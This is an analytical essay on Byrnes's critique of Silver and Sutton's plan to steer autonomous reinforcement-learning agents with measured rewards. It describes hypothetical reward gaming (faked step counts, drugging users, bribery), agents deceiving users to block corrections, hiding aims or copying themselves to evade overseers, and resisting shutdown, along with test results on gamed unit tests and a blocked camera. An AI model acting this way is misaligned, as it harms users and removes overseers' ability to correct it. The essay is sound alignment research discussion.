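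## The dispute over steering an autonomous learner with little feedback

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes a way to steer a capable agent that learns mostly by itself. Silver and Sutton would build its reward from measurements and let the user occasionally correct how they are combined. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025), a safety researcher who studies this kind of agent, argues that the plan would produce something like a human sociopath. He agrees that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning, but disagrees that a little feedback can control what such an agent pursues.

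### Rewards made of measurements

Silver and Sutton object to what they call prejudgement, as when an expert rates a cake recipe before anyone has baked it. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover a recipe that the expert would underrate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels, or the report of someone who has eaten the cake.

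No single measurement covers everything a user might want, so a neural network would choose and combine several measurements. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, and on exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. Users would also say from time to time how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the network accordingly.

Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels. They give no formula, but a simple version would be

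$$\pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_w(x_t)\Big], \qquad w^* = \arg\max_{w}\; F(\pi_w)$$

where $x_t$ stands for the measurements, $w$ for the network's settings and $F$ for the user's satisfaction. The agent looks for the policy that earns most under the current settings, while the system looks for settings whose policy pleases the user.

Suppose the daily reward is 0.5 × (steps / 10,000) + 0.5 × (hours of sleep / 8). If the agent gets the user to walk 16,000 steps on six hours' sleep, it earns 0.8 + 0.375 = 1.175. A day of 10,000 steps and eight hours' sleep earns only 1, so the agent pushes the user to walk more. After a week the user reports being exhausted, and the system changes the weights to 0.2 for steps and 0.8 for sleep. The 16,000-step day now earns 0.92 and the 10,000-step day still earns 1, so the agent lets the user sleep. With a reading every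 minute and a rating from the user every week, the system gets about 10,000 readings for each rating.

This resembles Singh and colleagues' search for a good reward, but with the user's satisfaction in place of fitness. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton call the lower-level reward intrinsic, but it depends on the user's goal, so it counts as external by the test applied to curiosity.

On a Google DeepMind podcast in April 2025, the presenter Hannah Fry pointed out that an agent told to minimise resting heart rate could aim for zero. Silver answered that feedback would catch such mistakes. He gave the same answer to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips covers the world with them, saying that the system would change its mixture of rewards once the paperclips began to distress people. He did not claim to have solved the problem and said it needed an enormous amount of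 research. The written version also includes the caveat that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Silver and Sutton concede that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They hope that the time physical experiments take will slow self-improvement. That constraint may be weak at Silver's own company. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe an agent learning "in a world built to teach it", which sounds like a simulation. Kahn reports that the company's head of reinforcement learning, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first to use AI to discover new learning algorithms, and that work doesn't have to wait for physical experiments either.

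### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes's case can be laid out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. An agent can game any reward that the proposal could build from measurements.
2. If every available reward is bad, a flexible way of choosing among them does not help.
3. Correcting an agent after the fact stops working once the agent can plan around the correction.
4. People are kind to each other partly because of innate social drives, which nobody yet knows how to write as a reward.

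Therefore, without some new technique, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would cooperate with people only while it served the agent's own goals. Byrnes thinks that a solution probably exists but that nobody has found it.

### Can an agent game every measured reward?

Byrnes describes how an agent could game the rewards in Silver and Sutton's examples. It could raise a user's step count by strapping their tracker to a paint shaker, or make them sleep longer by drugging them. An agent with five years to raise a Spanish exam score could bribe the examiner, or make copies of itself to steal money for tutors. If signs of happiness count toward the reward, an agent could increase its reward by forcing people to show them. Byrnes invites readers to write down any reward function for human well-being and offers to explain how an agent could game it.

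That challenge doesn't prove the point, and some rewards do seem safe from the agents that earn them. A robot arm that can only nudge a plug cannot fake a live connection. One reader of the essay noted that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, succeeded in games whose rules left it nothing to exploit. But Silver and Sutton want agents that act in the world for months and deal with people, and such agents would have far more ways to exploit their rewards. Developers miss loopholes even in simple settings, as they did with the boat that circled for points.

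Training might not find the worst loophole. Coercing the user may well maximise a step count, but the agent would have to discover this strategy, and clumsy early attempts would bring complaints. The outcome therefore depends heavily on human corrections.

### Would the corrections come in time?

Byrnes describes the reward network as choosing settings from a hundred-dimensional space, which he calls a snake pit because he thinks every setting in it is dangerous. But Silver and Sutton don't need any setting to stay safe forever. In the fitness example, the corrected weights are flawed too, since a user who slept 14 hours and never walked would earn the agent a reward of 1.4. That user would presumably complain, and the weights would change again. A series of flawed rewards can work if the system replaces each one before it does serious harm, so Byrnes's objection depends on the argument about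 correction.

The agent also has a reason to prevent corrections, because its reward is 1.175 a day while the user stays quiet and 1 a day after the complaint. If it can foresee this, it can keep the higher reward by preventing the complaint, perhaps by telling the user that exhaustion is a sign of progress. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest treating human feedback as the agent's overall objective, but then the agent gains from good ratings however it gets them. Safe interruptibility doesn't solve this problem, because its proof covers forced actions and not changes to the reward.

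Today's developers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, change something and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to make a lot of money, for quite a while. It would then fail abruptly when agents became good enough at planning to see their programmers as an obstacle and evade them, by hiding their aims or copying themselves elsewhere. Warning signs might not help, since developers would train away the bad behavior they could see and carry on.

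Several readers disputed this in the comments. One suggested that researchers might reasonably expect an agent's values to form while it is still too weak to manipulate anyone. Byrnes answered that a strong learner doesn't stop at the first strategy that worked, just as a chess program that learns early that losing its queen is bad still discovers queen sacrifices later.

But in another of Byrnes's examples, values learned earlier keep a person away from the experience that would overwrite them. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug, although it would be rewarding, because they don't want to become addicts. Byrnes's *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) describes the task as a race to install and verify good motives before an agent is sophisticated enough to undermine the tools that check them. So Byrnes accepts that there may be time to do this, but doubts that anyone knows how. A weekly satisfaction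 score does seem to provide little information for teaching values in whatever time there is.

Another reader suggested that a sympathiser of Silver might say alignment is an ordinary engineering problem and developers will have time to iterate before any AI can do irreparable damage. A related reply is that developers would have to solve gaming to make any progress on capability, because an AI that writes papers which only look good is a poor scientist.

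Byrnes answers the second point with a reward button that the owner presses only after checking the result. An owner who asks for a billion dollars can wait until the money is in the bank. The AI could become very good at earning money this way without caring about its owner, and the arrangement would last until the AI could seize the button. This answer seems right for results that are easy to check. Byrnes agrees that the button would not work for alignment research, where wrong answers can convince people.

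In the same discussion, Byrnes expected AI companies to fix the dishonesty of models like o3 very soon and without new ideas. But newer models still behaved badly in the 2026 tests by Lynch and colleagues. This counts against relying on ordinary debugging, although misbehaviour that shows up in tests is not the well-hidden kind that Byrnes fears most.

### Innate social drives and human text

In Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), an imaginary optimist fairly complains that nobody can just declare ruthlessness the default and leave others to disprove it. Byrnes's positive reason for expecting ruthlessness concerns where human kindness comes from.

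A person without social drives who sees a man queue for ice cream learns how to get some, which is useful if they already want it. Most people also feel a slight pull to copy him, especially if they admire him. Byrnes attributes this pull to the brain's own reward function, which makes fitting in and being liked rewarding in themselves. He told Shapira in an interview that this function is the ultimate source of human sociality and morality. An agent rewarded for heart rates and exam results would have no such pull. It might understand people's feelings very well, as a hunter understands an animal, but use that knowledge only to get its reward.

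Byrnes has spent years trying to work out how these drives operate. One difficulty is that the brain's social rewards seem to depend on what a person is thinking as well as what they do, so a program that scores only behaviour can't reproduce them. More training wouldn't supply them either, because developers give the learning algorithm its reward function.

The evidence comes almost entirely from humans. Intelligent sociopaths exist, which shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. It is harder to show that kindness needs an innate drive, since upbringing matters too. One reader argued that people learn most of their behaviour by imitation. Byrnes replied that people imitate because they want to. They are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does. That fits a drive behind the imitation, but it doesn't rule out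 other ways for a machine to acquire decent behaviour.

Pretraining on human text is the obvious candidate, because a language model learns to continue a text as people would and so picks up human habits without needing any reward for them. Byrnes grants that when such a model seems kind, this is some evidence that it has good tendencies. Kutasov and colleagues found that a small set of written advice greatly reduced a model's misbehaviour, which suggests that developers can strengthen those tendencies with fairly little effort. This seems the best reply to Byrnes for agents that start as language models, but it weakens as more of an agent's behaviour comes from later reinforcement learning. During that kind of training, o3 drifted towards pleasing its grader.

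Silver may be giving up this protection. Huang and Lin describe the company's planned system as "No pre-training. No imitation." Sovereign AI (2026), a British state investor in the company, describes agents that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data. By contrast, AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's main examples, started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million of its own. An agent built as the investors describe would have no human text to learn kindness from, though their descriptions may be imprecise and the design may change.

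### Sutton's answer

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X within days and set out a broader view later in 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable, though it could go well or badly. In a speech in Shanghai that September, he said that fear of AI was exaggerated and that people who benefit from the fear were stoking it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

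Little of this addresses Byrnes's premises. Part of Sutton's disagreement is over whether people should steer such agents at all. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton had already argued in 2023 that granting advanced agents autonomy might be desirable and even necessary. When Patel suggested giving AI robust values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to give. But he agreed that people should try to make the future good, and that change should be voluntary, not imposed. An agent that straps trackers to paint shakers would fail that standard too, so even on Sutton's view someone has to work out how to build an agent that meets it.

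Byrnes thinks Sutton overlooks the option of working on alignment first and sees only two others: building superintelligence as fast as possible, or banning it forever under a worldwide dictatorship.

### Drives for control

Most of the measurements that Silver and Sutton list give an agent a reason to seek control only as a means to something else. Empowerment, which rewards an agent for how much its choices affect what happens next, makes control itself the goal. A switched-off agent has no choices and therefore no empowerment, so this reward directly favours staying on.

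Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, that something similar holds for many ordinary goals. They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions $R$, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Suppose a left-hand door leads to one final state and a right-hand door leads to a choice of three, and the agent stays forever in the state it picks. If rewards are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent's power, meaning the average value of the best reward it can reach, is 1/2 behind the left-hand door and 3/4 behind the right. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is behind the right-hand door. A far-sighted optimal agent therefore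 goes right for three quarters of these goals. If being switched off is like the left-hand door, such an agent would avoid it for most goals.

The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, and an agent that acts optimally. The options on one side must also include a matching copy of those on the other. "Most goals" means most ways of shuffling rewards among states, but developers don't choose rewards that way. A trained network is also not an optimal agent, and the drive it learns may differ from its reward. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to many decision-makers that are not optimal. But Turner has also written that he sometimes wants to retract the original paper, because readers took it as a forecast of what training produces. The theorem gives some support to Byrnes's worry about agents that resist correction, but it doesn't show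 that Silver and Sutton's agent would be one.

Some researchers would reward an agent for increasing a person's empowerment instead of its own. The agent wouldn't need to know what the person wants, only to leave them more able to get it. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues used this idea to help people land a simulated spacecraft. In 2025, Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues trained a programming assistant to fill in the predictable parts of a program and leave the real decisions to the programmer. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time.

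However, a house or hospital contains more than one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner, late 2025) showed that a simulated assistant that increased one person's control could greatly reduce another's. Rewarding it for the control of both people eased the problem, but the person it was meant to assist then earned less reward. Problems arise even with one person, because people often want to give up options, for instance by marrying or signing a contract, and an agent rewarded for keeping their options open would have a reason to discourage them.

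### Shortening the agent's horizon

Sebastian Farquhar, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different remedy in January 2025. Their method, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), limits how far ahead the agent's reward reaches. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by everything that follows from it, whereas MONA uses only

$$r_t + m_t$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $m_t$ is an overseer's opinion of whether the action looks like a good idea for the long run. Later rewards do not flow back to earlier steps.

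The fitness agent could ask for the user's tracker in order to put it on a paint shaker. The request earns nothing that day, but the fake steps then earn 1 a day for 30 days. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the plan's discounted return is about 25.8, compared with 8.0 for 31 days of honest coaching at 0.3 a day. Under MONA, the request is worth 0 plus the overseer's approval, and coaching is worth 0.3 plus approval. An overseer who sees little point in the request can therefore steer the agent toward coaching without having to guess what the tracker is for.

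In one test of MONA, a simulated robot earned a reward for every box it pushed into a hole, though the designers wanted only one box delivered. A camera was supposed to stop the robot after the first. With ordinary training, the robot learned to block the camera with a box and then deliver more, but with MONA it delivered only one. In another test, a language model wrote unit tests and then the code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, and MONA prevented this. MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step, such as moving a tracker that the agent already holds.

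MONA brings back the step-by-step judgement that autonomous learning was supposed to remove. A fitness agent that proposed one plan a day would need 365 approvals a year instead of 52 ratings. A reward model or another AI could supply the approvals, but it might add its own errors. MONA also brings back prejudgement, since the overseer has to decide before seeing the consequences. An agent trained this way has no incentive to follow a long-term plan whose merit the overseer can't see, and Silver and Sutton hope to gain such plans from experience. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting and reluctantly agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably need long-term goals.

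### What would favour each side

Both sides expect today's agents to behave well, so their good behaviour does little to settle the dispute. Byrnes predicts a long run of successes before a sudden failure, and this prediction is hard to refute until an agent is capable enough to cause such a failure.

Researchers could get some evidence by training agents of increasing ability on measured rewards in a sealed simulation, with a user who complains occasionally and whom the agent can deceive. The results would favour Silver and Sutton if stronger agents needed no more complaints than weaker ones and accepted corrections even when they could easily prevent them and saw no sign that anyone was watching. The results would favour Byrnes if the stronger agents put their effort into manipulating the user's ratings and retraining only made the deception harder to find.

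Another useful comparison would be between two equally capable agents with the same rewards, only one of which started from human text. If the agent that started without human text treated people just as well when it could gain by harming them, innate drives and their substitutes would matter less than Byrnes believes. Silver's company may build an agent that starts without human text.
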